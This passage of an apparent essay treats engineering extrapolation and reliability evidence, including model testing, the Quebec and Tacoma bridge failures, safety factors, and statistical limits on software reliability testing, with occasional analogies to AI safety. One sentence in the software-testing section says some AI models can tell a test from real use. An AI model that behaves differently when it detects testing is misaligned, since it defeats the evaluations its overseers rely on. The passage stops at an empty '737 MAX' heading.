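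A small model towed in water can't match the ship's Froude and Reynolds numbers at the same time. The 1/25-scale model has the right Froude number at 4 knots, but to have the right Reynolds number it would need to go 500 knots, 25 times as fast as the ship. Matching both would require a liquid whose ratio of viscosity to density was 1/125 that of water, and even mercury's is about 1/9 that of water.

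Froude's method matches the Froude number but not the Reynolds number, and corrects for friction separately. It works if the waves and the friction hardly affect each other. This condition does not follow from the pi theorem, so the evidence for it had to come from ships.

### Propellers without a theory

Froude wanted to know the resistance of a hull that was already designed, but aircraft designers after the First World War had the harder problem of choosing a propeller's shape. They could treat each slice of a blade as a small wing, but the result needed corrections for effects such as interference between blades. In *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, William Durand and E. P. Lesley of Stanford University compared this approach with tests and called the state of the corrections "far from satisfactory".

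Durand and Lesley had been working around the problem since 1917. They made 48 model propellers that differed systematically in shape and measured them in a wind tunnel. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* added 16 more with other forms, sections or pitch ratios (the pitch is how far the blade's angle would carry it forward in one turn). For each propeller, they also varied the air speed and rotation speed. According to Just Car Guy's *The Durand Lesley Propeller Collection* (2015), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti later made this work a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He saw it as an example of how engineers can get the data they need by varying parameters when no adequate theory exists.

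Testing model propellers replaced the theory of how a blade's shape affects its performance. A designer could look up the tested shapes nearest to the one he had in mind and estimate the values in between. To apply the results to a full-size aeroplane, he still needed a similarity law. The important quantity is the airspeed divided by the product of the rotation rate and the diameter. It is 0.8 for both a 1 m model turning 30 times a second in a 24 m/s wind and a 3 m propeller turning 20 times a second at 48 m/s, so the two should have nearly the same efficiency.

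That law leaves out viscosity and the compression of air, and compression becomes important as the blade tips approach the speed of sound. Durand and Lesley therefore measured five full-size propellers on an aeroplane and compared them with wind-tunnel models of the same shape (*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, 1926).

The tables also contained a pattern for theorists to explain. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* plots the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both divided by the speed of flight. Over the range that mattered for flying, the points fell on a straight line.

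### How little theory is enough?

None of these engineers could calculate the answer from first principles. Hodgkinson couldn't predict when a plate would buckle, and Durand and Lesley had no good theory of blades. They needed only enough theory to list the variables that mattered and find a combination of them that would stay constant, or nearly so, as the size changed, and they got the rest by measurement.

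Some extrapolations have worked with even less, as the masons' arches did, but the masons could not have justified relying on them in advance.

Froude's work on friction is a more serious challenge, because he did have a justification. He towed planks up to 50 feet long and needed figures for 300-foot ships. The friction on each square foot fell as the plank got longer, apparently because the front of the plank set the water moving, so the rear met water already moving in the same direction. But Froude admitted in his *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments* that the law governing the decrease "has yet to be discovered", so he had no constant combination to rely on.

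He instead used two extreme assumptions, that the friction per square foot would stop falling at 50 feet or that it would keep falling at the same rate to 300. He argued that the truth must lie between them and that the choice would not make a very great difference. From his figures for varnish at 600 feet a minute, the average friction over a 300-foot surface is about 0.23 pounds per square foot if the fall stops at 50 feet, and about 0.18 if it continues at the average rate he measured between the twentieth and fiftieth foot. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the fall was already slowing.

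An uncertainty of a fifth of the friction is tolerable when choosing an engine, particularly when friction is only about half of the total resistance. So an engineer can sometimes do without a similarity law if he can put limits on how wrong he might be. Froude's limits still depended on some theory. He had a physical reason to think that the friction would not start to rise again beyond 50 feet. A line fitted to his measurements would not have given him that reason, and the trend lines that people fit to AI models don't provide one either. He was also lucky that the friction was no longer falling steeply at 50 feet. If it had been, his two assumptions would have given answers too far apart to design a ship with.

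## How have carefully calculated designs failed?

By 1900 bridge engineers had far better theory than Hodgkinson had for his tubes, and could calculate the force in every main member of a large steel bridge. Yet the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940. Arithmetic errors were not the main cause of either collapse.

### Quebec

The Quebec Bridge was meant to carry trains over the St Lawrence. It was a cantilever bridge, in which two arms reach out from the piers and hold up a shorter span between them. On 29 August 1907, the southern half collapsed while workers were still extending it over the river. Seventy-five of them died and 11 survived, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*.

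The first plans for the Quebec Bridge had a main span of 1,600 feet. In May 1900 the bridge company lengthened it to 1,800 feet (549 m) on the advice of its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who was counting on permission to use higher stresses in the steel. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) describes what went wrong afterward.

A designer has to guess a bridge's own weight, the *dead load*, before sizing its members. He then calculates the members' weight from the drawings, corrects the guess and repeats this until the two agree. The Phoenix Bridge Company, which designed and built the Quebec Bridge, skipped the correction in the rush after funding arrived in 1903. In April 1904 its designing engineer, Szlapka, expected the bridge to weigh at most 62.7 million pounds, but the finished steel weighed about 74 million.

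Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, when part of the bridge already stood. He later explained that he had estimated about 7 per cent more strain, saw no remedy and judged it "not a fatal increase" (*Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, Structure magazine). The Royal Commission put the error at fully 10 per cent in the main chords, the long members along the top and bottom, and said this alone would have been reason to condemn the bridge.

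But the bridge fell mainly because a lower chord near the main pier was too weak, not because of the extra weight. The chord failed at only three quarters of the greatest working load in its specification, and it would still have been too weak if Szlapka had got the weight right and kept the same details.

The chord was a column 57 feet long, made of four upright steel webs with a total cross-section of 780 square inches. A lattice of light diagonal bars joined the webs so they would act together. When the load runs exactly along the column's axis, the lattice carries little force. But a load *P* tilted by a small angle *θ* (in radians) has a sideways part *S* = *Pθ*, which the lattice must carry.

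At the highest stress that Cooper allowed, 24,000 pounds per square inch, the chord would carry 18.7 million pounds. Prichard, a bridge engineer of the time, recommended designing for an angle of 0.015, less than one degree. At that angle the sideways force is about 281,000 pounds, and given the layout of the bars, the most heavily loaded bar carries 0.54 of that force, or 152,000 pounds. At a permitted stress of 40,000 pounds per square inch, that bar needs a cross-section of 3.8 square inches, but Szlapka gave it 1.15.

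The theory did not specify what angle Szlapka should use. When the Royal Commission applied the published methods to this one bar, it got areas from 0.75 to 7.04 square inches, and Szlapka's figure was within that range. Each formula contained a guess about how crooked a real column is, even though the formulas looked like mechanics.

Engineers had based their formulas for the webs on tests of small columns, and nobody had tested a column of the same form as Szlapka's chord. The commissioners found 176 usable results for built-up columns, and the largest column had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches. When Szlapka started work, the largest column with a published result had a cross-section of 26 square inches, a thirtieth of the area of his chord.

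He could have tested a compression chord, because the Phoenix works had the most powerful compression testing machine in existence and the company's president had ordered that his engineers be given any special test they requested. The engineers used the machine for 78 tests on eyebars, which work in tension, but did not test the compression chords.

After the collapse, the company built a one-third-scale model of the chord and crushed it. The rivets of the lattice sheared without warning at 26,850 pounds per square inch, and three engineers watching closely could not tell which part had failed first. The Commission then had a second model made with twice as many rivets in the lattice connections and 50% more metal in the bars. These changes added only a little steel, but the second model held until 37,000 pounds per square inch, more than a third higher, when the webs themselves buckled.

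I think Fairbairn's methods, by then sixty years old, would probably have prevented this failure. My one reservation is that the first model's reading was above the 24,000 that Cooper allowed. William Burr, the professor who ran the test, reduced it to about 19,000 by correcting for friction in the machine and for the small rivets being stronger than full-size ones. That is close to the stress in the real chord when it failed, but Burr knew what answer he was looking for. An engineer in 1904 who accepted the uncorrected reading might have passed the chord, although he would at least have seen the lattice fail before the webs did.

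Engineers had some warning before the collapse. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* reports that the bend in one compression member grew from 19 to 57 mm in two weeks. The companies' engineers argued about whether the bend had been there all along. Cooper called for work to stop on 29 August, and the bridge fell that evening.

The Royal Commission blamed errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper, and said these errors did not come from neglect, a wish to save money or ignorance of what the profession knew. In the Commission's view, the profession did not know enough in 1908 to build a safe bridge of this span without using considerably more metal than better knowledge would have required.

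### Tacoma's slender deck

The designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on the *deflection theory* of suspension bridges. Earlier engineers had calculated the forces as if the cable kept its shape when traffic crossed. The deflection theory allows for the change of shape. A taut cable resists being pulled out of line, and this takes some of the work off the deck. The bending moment left for the deck at any point is

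*M* = *M*₀ − *hy* − (*H* + *h*)*v*

where *M*₀ is the moment that the traffic would cause if the deck were an ordinary beam, *H* is the horizontal pull of the cable under the bridge's own weight, *h* is the extra pull due to the traffic, *y* is the sag of the cable at that point and *v* is how far the deck moves down. The older theory left out the last term. A long, heavy span has a large *H*, so the last term can cancel much of the moment, and the engineer can use a lighter deck.

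All of this is correct, and it saved a lot of steel. Moisseiff also extended it to wind, which he treated as a steady sideways push shared by the deck and cables. At Tacoma he used girders only 8 feet deep for a 2,800-foot span, or 1/350 of its length. The deck could resist the steady push of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it. That wind blew at about 42 miles an hour (19 m/s) on 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened.

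The equation above does not include time, so an engineer can use it to calculate where the deck comes to rest under a load, but not whether the deck will start to move and keep moving. Wind had already shaken suspension bridges until they failed. It wrecked part of the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 and the Wheeling bridge, in what is now West Virginia, in 1854. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used weight, stiff trusses and extra stays to prevent this motion, although he had no theory of it. Later designers had a good theory of how a deck rests under a load, and they built bridges with much less stiffness than Roebling's.

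### Resonance and flutter

Physics textbooks long used Tacoma as their example of resonance. The simplest equation for a swaying or twisting deck shows why engineers object. It is

*mx″* + *cx′* + *kx* = *F*(*t*)

where *x* is the displacement, *x′* its speed, *x″* its acceleration, *m* the mass, *c* the damping (friction that drains energy from the motion), *k* the stiffness and *F*(*t*) the force from outside. For twisting, *x* is an angle and the other quantities change to match. Engineers usually state the damping as a ratio, *ζ* = *c*/(2√(*km*)), which equals 1 when there is just enough friction to stop the deck from swinging past its resting point. A steel bridge has very little damping, and 0.5 per cent, or *ζ* = 0.005, is a reasonable figure.

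A steady force *F*₀ moves the deck by *F*₀/*k*. In *resonance*, an outside force of the same strength pushes back and forth at the deck's natural frequency. The motion grows until friction removes as much energy per cycle as the force supplies. Its amplitude is then 1/(2*ζ*) times the steady displacement, which is 100 times for this bridge. The motion reaches nearly two thirds of that amplitude in about 32 cycles. If the frequency of the force changes, the motion dies down.

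*Flutter* needs no rhythm in the wind. When the deck twists, it changes the angle at which it meets the wind and so changes the force on itself. For some shapes and wind speeds, this extra force pushes in the direction in which the deck is already moving. In the equation it is proportional to *x′*, so it can be combined with the damping:

*mx″* + (*c* − *a*)*x′* + *kx* = 0

Here *a* grows with wind speed. The course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that once *a* exceeds *c*, the total damping is negative and the smallest movement grows exponentially. If the wind lowers the damping ratio from 0.5 per cent to minus 1 per cent, each swing is about 6.5 per cent larger than the one before, so the motion doubles every 11 cycles. The equation sets no upper limit, although in practice other effects slow the growth. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* compares the process to a player's steady breath sustaining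 the vibration in a clarinet.

Billah and Scanlan disputed the textbook explanation of the bridge's failure in their 1991 paper, *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure, and Undergraduate Physics Textbooks*. In the preface, reproduced on *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*, they call forced resonance and self-excitation "fundamentally different phenomena" both physically and mathematically.

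The wind did not push in time with the deck's twisting, so the textbook account of resonance does not fit. Air flowing past a blunt object sheds whirls, or vortices, alternately from its two edges, and these push on it rhythmically. At 42 miles an hour, a deck 8 feet deep sheds roughly one vortex a second, but the deck was twisting about once every five seconds. According to Structure magazine, engineers think vortices did cause the milder up-and-down motion that drivers had noticed for months, and that this motion limits itself. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* describes a more direct test. If the twisting were a resonance, it should have peaked at one wind speed and weakened above it, but Feldman found no such peak in 2003.

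Engineers could see all this in small models without a complete theory of the airflow. The federal inquiry of 1941 included wind-tunnel measurements on a section of the deck, which showed how its damping changed with the wind. Frederick Farquharson at the University of Washington was already testing models when the bridge fell, and had suggested changing the shape of the deck's edges. According to Ketchum, engineers today also measure the aerodynamics of a deck's shape in a wind tunnel, then put the results into a computer model of the whole bridge.

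### Would a proof have covered it?

Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, used a bridge like this one to argue about whether mathematical guarantees could make AI safe. Shah imagined a designer who assumes that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some value *K*, proves that it will stand, and then sees it fall through resonance. Kosoy replied that a proof covering every force below *K* would also cover resonance. She said that resonance follows from the equations of motion and doesn't have to be added to the model, so a designer needs reasonable assumptions rather than a list of every way the bridge could fail. Shah answered that a designer who had never thought of resonance might set *K* too low, or might write a model in which resonance did not appear.

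Kosoy is right about the mathematics. The worst force that stays within the limit *K* pushes at full strength in the direction of motion and reverses whenever the deck does. Its effect is 4/π times that of a smooth back-and-forth force with the same peak, so at 0.5 per cent damping it moves the deck up to about 127 times as far as a steady force *K* would. A designer can prove that no force within the limit moves the deck farther, whatever its rhythm, without knowing about resonance.

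To get this guarantee, however, the designer has to allow for very large movements. If a steady wind of strength *K* pushes the deck sideways by 10 cm, the bridge has to survive a swing of 12.7 m. The designer would rather make assumptions about the frequency of the forces too, and Kosoy allowed for this. A smoothly varying force at half the natural frequency moves the deck only 1.33 times as far as a steady one. But the proof then depends on which frequencies wind and traffic can produce, and the designer can learn that only from measurements.

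Shah's account is closer to what happened at Tacoma. Resonance can be derived from the equations of motion, but the deflection theory is static. It has no terms for mass or damping, so it can't predict resonance.

Flutter is also a harder case for Kosoy than the example they argued about. Suppose a designer does use the equation of motion. He measures the force of the wind on a deck that is standing still, sets *K* comfortably above it and proves his theorem. When the deck twists, the force *ax′* grows with the motion and eventually passes any *K* he could have chosen, so the theorem no longer applies. Kosoy's condition that the assumptions be realistic covers this case in principle. But to meet it, the designer has to know that a moving deck creates forces of its own, which is the kind of thing Shah said people overlook. He could then include the air in the model or measure the forces on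 a moving deck. With a proof, he doesn't have to list the failures that follow from his equations, but he still has to find every force that belongs in them.

### A failure every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker suggested in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977) that such failures happen about every 30 years. The usual list starts with Robert Stephenson's cast-iron railway bridge over the Dee at Chester, which broke under a train in 1847. The Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in 1879, the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. In 1970, steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales and at Melbourne. The gaps between these dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

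Their explanation was that the first engineers to use a new type of bridge are careful because they know how little they know. After some successes, others make the type longer or lighter. At some point, an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges becomes large enough to determine whether the bridge stands. By then the designers are using a method whose limits they did not learn for themselves. Thirty years would be about one professional generation.

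The explanation fits Quebec and Tacoma well. The latticing rules had worked for 25 years on columns of ordinary size. Wind had visibly moved the decks of some bridges built just before Tacoma with heavier decks, including the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York (1939), but none of those bridges had fallen.

The thirty-year spacing is much less convincing, because it rests on only four gaps between five dates chosen from a long record of bridge failures. Adding Wheeling in 1854, or the second Quebec Bridge, whose centre span fell into the river in 1916 while workers were lifting it into place, would break the regular spacing. Excluding the 1916 accident because it came from a faulty casting rather than an outgrown theory would make the pattern depend on how accidents are classified after the fact. The list also omits the types of bridge that engineers stretched for decades without a disaster,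 so we can't use it to estimate how often stretching a design leads to one.

### What a safety factor covers

Engineers use safety factors to allow for uncertainty in their figures. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) and the discussion of the specifications printed with it show that the bridge had a much smaller safety margin than older practice allowed. The designers of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, the only earlier bridge with a similar span, had to keep the stress below a quarter of the steel's tensile strength. Cooper's 24,000 pounds per square inch was more than two fifths of what the full-size eyebars at Quebec could bear, and close to their *elastic limit* of 28,000, beyond which steel does not spring back to its original shape.

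A safety factor works well against errors in the size of something the designer has calculated, such as a load a little heavier than expected or steel a little weaker. Even the thin margin at Quebec might have absorbed the mistake in the weight, since 10 per cent more than 24,000 is 26,400.

The safety factor for the webs did not protect the lattice. With Prichard's angle, the stress in Szlapka's lattice bar comes to 132,000 pounds per square inch, more than twice its breaking stress. A structure's safety depends on the kind of failure it is least able to resist, and an engineer can calculate a safety factor only for the kinds he has thought of. A large factor on the wrong quantity therefore gives no protection. Huerta's thin arch, for example, had much more strength than it needed but was about to fold up. Physicists made an error of the same kind when they left an important reaction out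 of their yield forecast for the Castle Bravo bomb test.

If flutter doubles a bridge deck's twisting every 11 cycles and each cycle takes five seconds, a deck that can survive twice as much twisting will last another 55 seconds.

Safety factors can protect against failures that nobody foresaw. If Cooper had kept to the Forth Bridge's proportions, with thicker chords and lattices to match, his bridge might well have stood even if nobody had understood latticing any better. Roebling's heavy, stiff decks also resisted a kind of motion that he could not calculate. Extra material helps against an unforeseen failure when it happens to strengthen the part that would otherwise fail, and for many structures it often does. People dispute whether anything comparable exists for AI, and some claim that AI has no safety factor.

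Even for bridges, extra material has to go in the right place. When engineers replaced the Tacoma bridge in 1950, they used open trusses 33 feet deep, which let the wind through and were far harder to twist than the old 8-foot girders. They tested the design in a wind tunnel first. Thicker steel in the old girders would have strengthened the deck but kept the shape that drew energy from the wind.

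## How much testing would show that a system almost never fails?

Engineers who can't think of every way a system might fail can still run it for a long time and watch for failures. A long trial can expose faults that nobody put into a model, just as the sandbags tested the shelf's screws. But some systems must fail so rarely that any trial of practical length would probably end without a failure, even if the failure rate were hundreds of times the acceptable limit.

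### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of failing each time somebody uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. It survives one use with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If somebody tries it *n* times and it never fails, large values of *p* become hard to believe. Statisticians usually reject any value that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the largest value they can't reject satisfies

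(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has lost no patients in 100 operations can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the risk of losing one is below about 3% per operation.

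The same rule applies to running time. To show at 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, it has to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. For 99% confidence, it has to run for 4.6 billion hours without one.

Demanding a billion hours is reasonable because fleets are large. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, consider an airliner type with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. If a critical system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each flight, the chance that the fleet never has the failure is under 3%. At one in ten million it is 70%, and at one in a hundred million it is 96.5%.

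### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

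That is the most favourable case, in which nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just put a limit on it, the testers would need to see about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. Four million miles without one would be enough to show that the system injures people no more often than human drivers do.

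Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate that their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. Some developers have since released their cars and collected the miles in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported more than 100 million miles in 2025. But the rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same throughout, and Waymo changed the software along the way and drove most of those miles in places with little snow.

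In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) require the inputs in future use to have exactly the same distribution as those in the operating record, and they give an example of why a similar distribution isn't enough. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's record contains no such combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even if the record contains millions of hours without failure. Another developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS, but the software stopped working when they switched on a GPS jammer. The requirement also isn't met if a system can tell a test from real use, as some AI models can.

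### A million years of testing

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long such testing would take for an aircraft's flight controls. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰, hours before it fails, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure. Ten copies running at once would reduce this to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and that stopping at the first failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure probability.

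Computers have become much cheaper since then, so this argument needs another look. To meet the requirement, a flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than 2.8 in every 10¹⁵ inputs. At that limit, a tester would expect to try about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs before finding a failure. Ashmore (2014) reports in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that one processor core could run a small control algorithm about a million times a second. A thousand cores at that speed could test that many inputs in about four days.

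Running the program is therefore no longer always the obstacle. The tester also has to check whether each answer was right, and when Ashmore's team included this step, the rate fell to 320 tests a second for each core. At that rate, the thousand cores would need 36 years. The test inputs must also be like those of real flights. If the simulator leaves out a situation that arises once in ten million flights, and the program always fails in that situation, no number of simulated flights will reveal the failure.

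### Systems that can pass

Testing can show that a system is reliable enough when the requirement is modest. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor when the sensors show a dangerous condition. Its failure rate had to be below one in a thousand demands. This was acceptable because the designers had other defences, including a simple second shutdown system that used no software. To show this reliability with 99% confidence, the computer had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, and the operating company owned a simulator that could produce them.

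Littlewood and Wright asked how much more testing the computer should need if it failed partway through and was then repaired. Restarting the same test would be too lenient, because even a bad system will eventually pass if it is retested enough times. An early failure is also a sign of poor work. Under their rule, a computer that failed on the 1,000th demand would have to handle another 5,635 without a failure after the repair. One that failed on the last demand of the first test would need only 2,033 more, because it had already handled so many without failing. The rule assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a worse fault.

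Other programs are small enough to test completely. Ashmore gives the example of one whose inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. There are 2²⁷, or about 134 million, combinations, and 32 cores each running 320 checked tests a second would finish them in under four hours. Testing every combination is a proof by cases, so it needs no assumption about which inputs are common. But it quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With a fourth 8-bit number, the tests would take 39 days, and with a fifth, 27 years.

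### Extending the line

Programmers usually fix the bugs they find during testing, so failures become rarer as testing continues. A *reliability growth model* is a curve fitted to that improvement and used to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. If such models worked for very low failure rates, nobody would have to observe those rates directly.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from a program called A1:

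| Bug | Probability of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On that line, each fix cuts the failure probability by about three quarters. The line drops below the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ at the 24th bug, so the programmers would have to find and remove 23.

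The 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. Testing ten inputs a second, the programmers would need 340,000 years to find it. Finding the last bug in each of the other five programs in the experiment would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

A steeper or shallower line would hardly change this, because the last bug that must be fixed always has a failure rate just above the requirement, and finding it takes nearly as long as testing the finished program.

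The data don't justify skipping the wait by fixing a few more bugs and extrapolating the line for the rest. The lowest failure rate in the data is more than 200 billion times the required one, and nothing in the data shows that the line stays straight that far. The line doesn't fit the six points very well either. Most of the improvement came from the first two fixes, and the later ones cut the failure rate by only about a third each. A line through the last four points reaches the requirement after about 68 bugs instead of 23. Froude also extrapolated his friction figures beyond his data, but only sixfold, and he had a physical reason for the limits he set. Nobody has a comparable reason for bugs, which depend on what a programmer happened to get wrong.

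### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers can also build a reliable system from unreliable parts by using several of them. Suppose three computers each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong answer, and the system uses the majority answer. The system goes wrong only if at least two computers do. If they fail independently, the probability of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Testers can measure a one-in-a-million failure probability for each computer, so they seem to be able to establish a far smaller one for the system without testing for it.

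If the computers have separate boxes and power supplies, it is reasonable to assume that failures from worn-out parts are independent. But if all three run the same program, they share its bugs, so failures from bugs are not independent. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write different programs from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this hope in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with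 those of a 28th program that they had checked very thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007. At that rate, eight independent programs would fail on the same input less than once in 10¹⁸ tests. The experiment rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

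Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed the result.

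A second program can still be useful. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if they disagreed by too much, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways turned the signals red when their two programs disagreed. In both cases, the second program catches some errors, and the system has a safe response when it does. But engineers can't multiply the two programs' failure rates together and claim the result as the failure rate of the whole system.

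A more careful experiment couldn't justify multiplying the failure rates either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, two should fail together about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. If the real rate were once in 10⁷ hours, more than 300 times worse, a hundred-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of seeing no joint failure. Experiments can therefore detect programs that fail together too often, but can't confirm that joint failures are rare enough.

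*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes how N-version programming has come back because AI models now write programs cheaply. Twenty-seven programs from one model may well share more mistakes than twenty-seven from different students, so anyone who relies on them should repeat Knight and Leveson's test first.

### Adding other evidence

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two British-based specialists in software reliability, reached much the same limit in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record lets someone predict. Suppose that an assessor begins with no idea of the failure probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* uses without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another *m* is

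(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

A system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running for that long again without failing. After one year without a failure, it has about a 9% chance of running for another ten. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the other evidence available at the time, including growth models, diverse programs and proof, and concluded that none of it could justify a claimed failure rate anywhere near 10⁻⁹ per hour.

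Assuming that an assessor knows only the test record is unrealistic, though. In the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread of December 2025, a researcher makes this criticism of Kalra and Paddock. He points out that nobody would put a self-driving car on the road without many precautions, so his group asked how much test driving adds to the confidence people already had.

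Bertolino and Strigini suggest relying on the claim that a program has no dangerous faults at all. People try to show this by inspecting the program or proving things about it, whereas testers estimate how often it fails. A program without dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, however long it runs, so the probability that a program has none is a lower limit on the probability that it runs for any given time without a dangerous failure.

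Later work, including a 2013 paper by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, combines this with a clean test record. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, she assumes the failure rate that makes her forecast worst. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a very high rate would have shown up in the tests and a very low one would do little harm later. After *n* clean uses, the program has at least a 97% chance of surviving *n* more and a 93% chance of surviving ten times as many. The assessor who began with no information could claim only 9% for the longer period.

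Nearly all of that 93% comes from the 90% she started with, so the source of the 90% matters a great deal. Bertolino and Strigini think such figures are plausible for very simple programs, or for a single kind of failure that a formal proof has ruled out. To estimate such a figure, the assessor would need to know how often programs that passed the same checks later turned out to have faults. They say nobody was collecting those statistics.

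They would still test a program that somebody had declared perfect. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

### Why airliners are so reliable

Airliners seem to have such reliability, which is strange if nobody can demonstrate it in advance. Airlines worldwide now have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights.

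European guidance on aircraft systems explains why the limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flying hour. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flying hours, and systems failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident from systems failures per ten million hours. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that about a hundred possible systems failures could destroy an airliner, so each could occur at most once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

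Engineers calculate that figure instead of testing for it. They put measured failure rates for the parts into a *fault tree*, a diagram of which failures have to happen together to cause a disaster. They also duplicate parts so that no single failure can be catastrophic, and they test the parts, the whole aircraft and the crew's procedures. Software standards prescribe how to write and check the code, with stricter rules where a fault could do more harm, and engineers don't calculate a failure rate for it.

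The results of a fault tree depend on the failure probabilities assigned to its individual parts. Ashmore gives an example in which an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup fails with probability 10⁻² and the third part with probability 10⁻⁵. If the engineers treat the program as practically perfect, the third part looks like the main danger and they spend their effort on it. If they can justify a failure probability no lower than 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the probability that the third part fails.

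The sociologist John Downer, in his book *Rational Accidents*, doubts that certification can explain airliners' safety record, because tests and calculations always depend on judgments about whether the test resembles real flight and whether the analysts have thought of everything. Those judgments can't be reliable to one part in a billion. He thinks airliners are safe because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Thousands of nearly identical aircraft fly for decades, investigators examine the accidents in great detail, and manufacturers keep what worked when they design the next model. On this account, certification mostly checks that a new aircraft is similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply.

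The service experience Downer describes resembles the carpenter's, but with much better records. It is still limited by the rule of three. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to collect the required three billion failure-free hours. Service can show that a type of airliner rarely crashes, but it can't confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a particular failure either.

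### The 737 MAX

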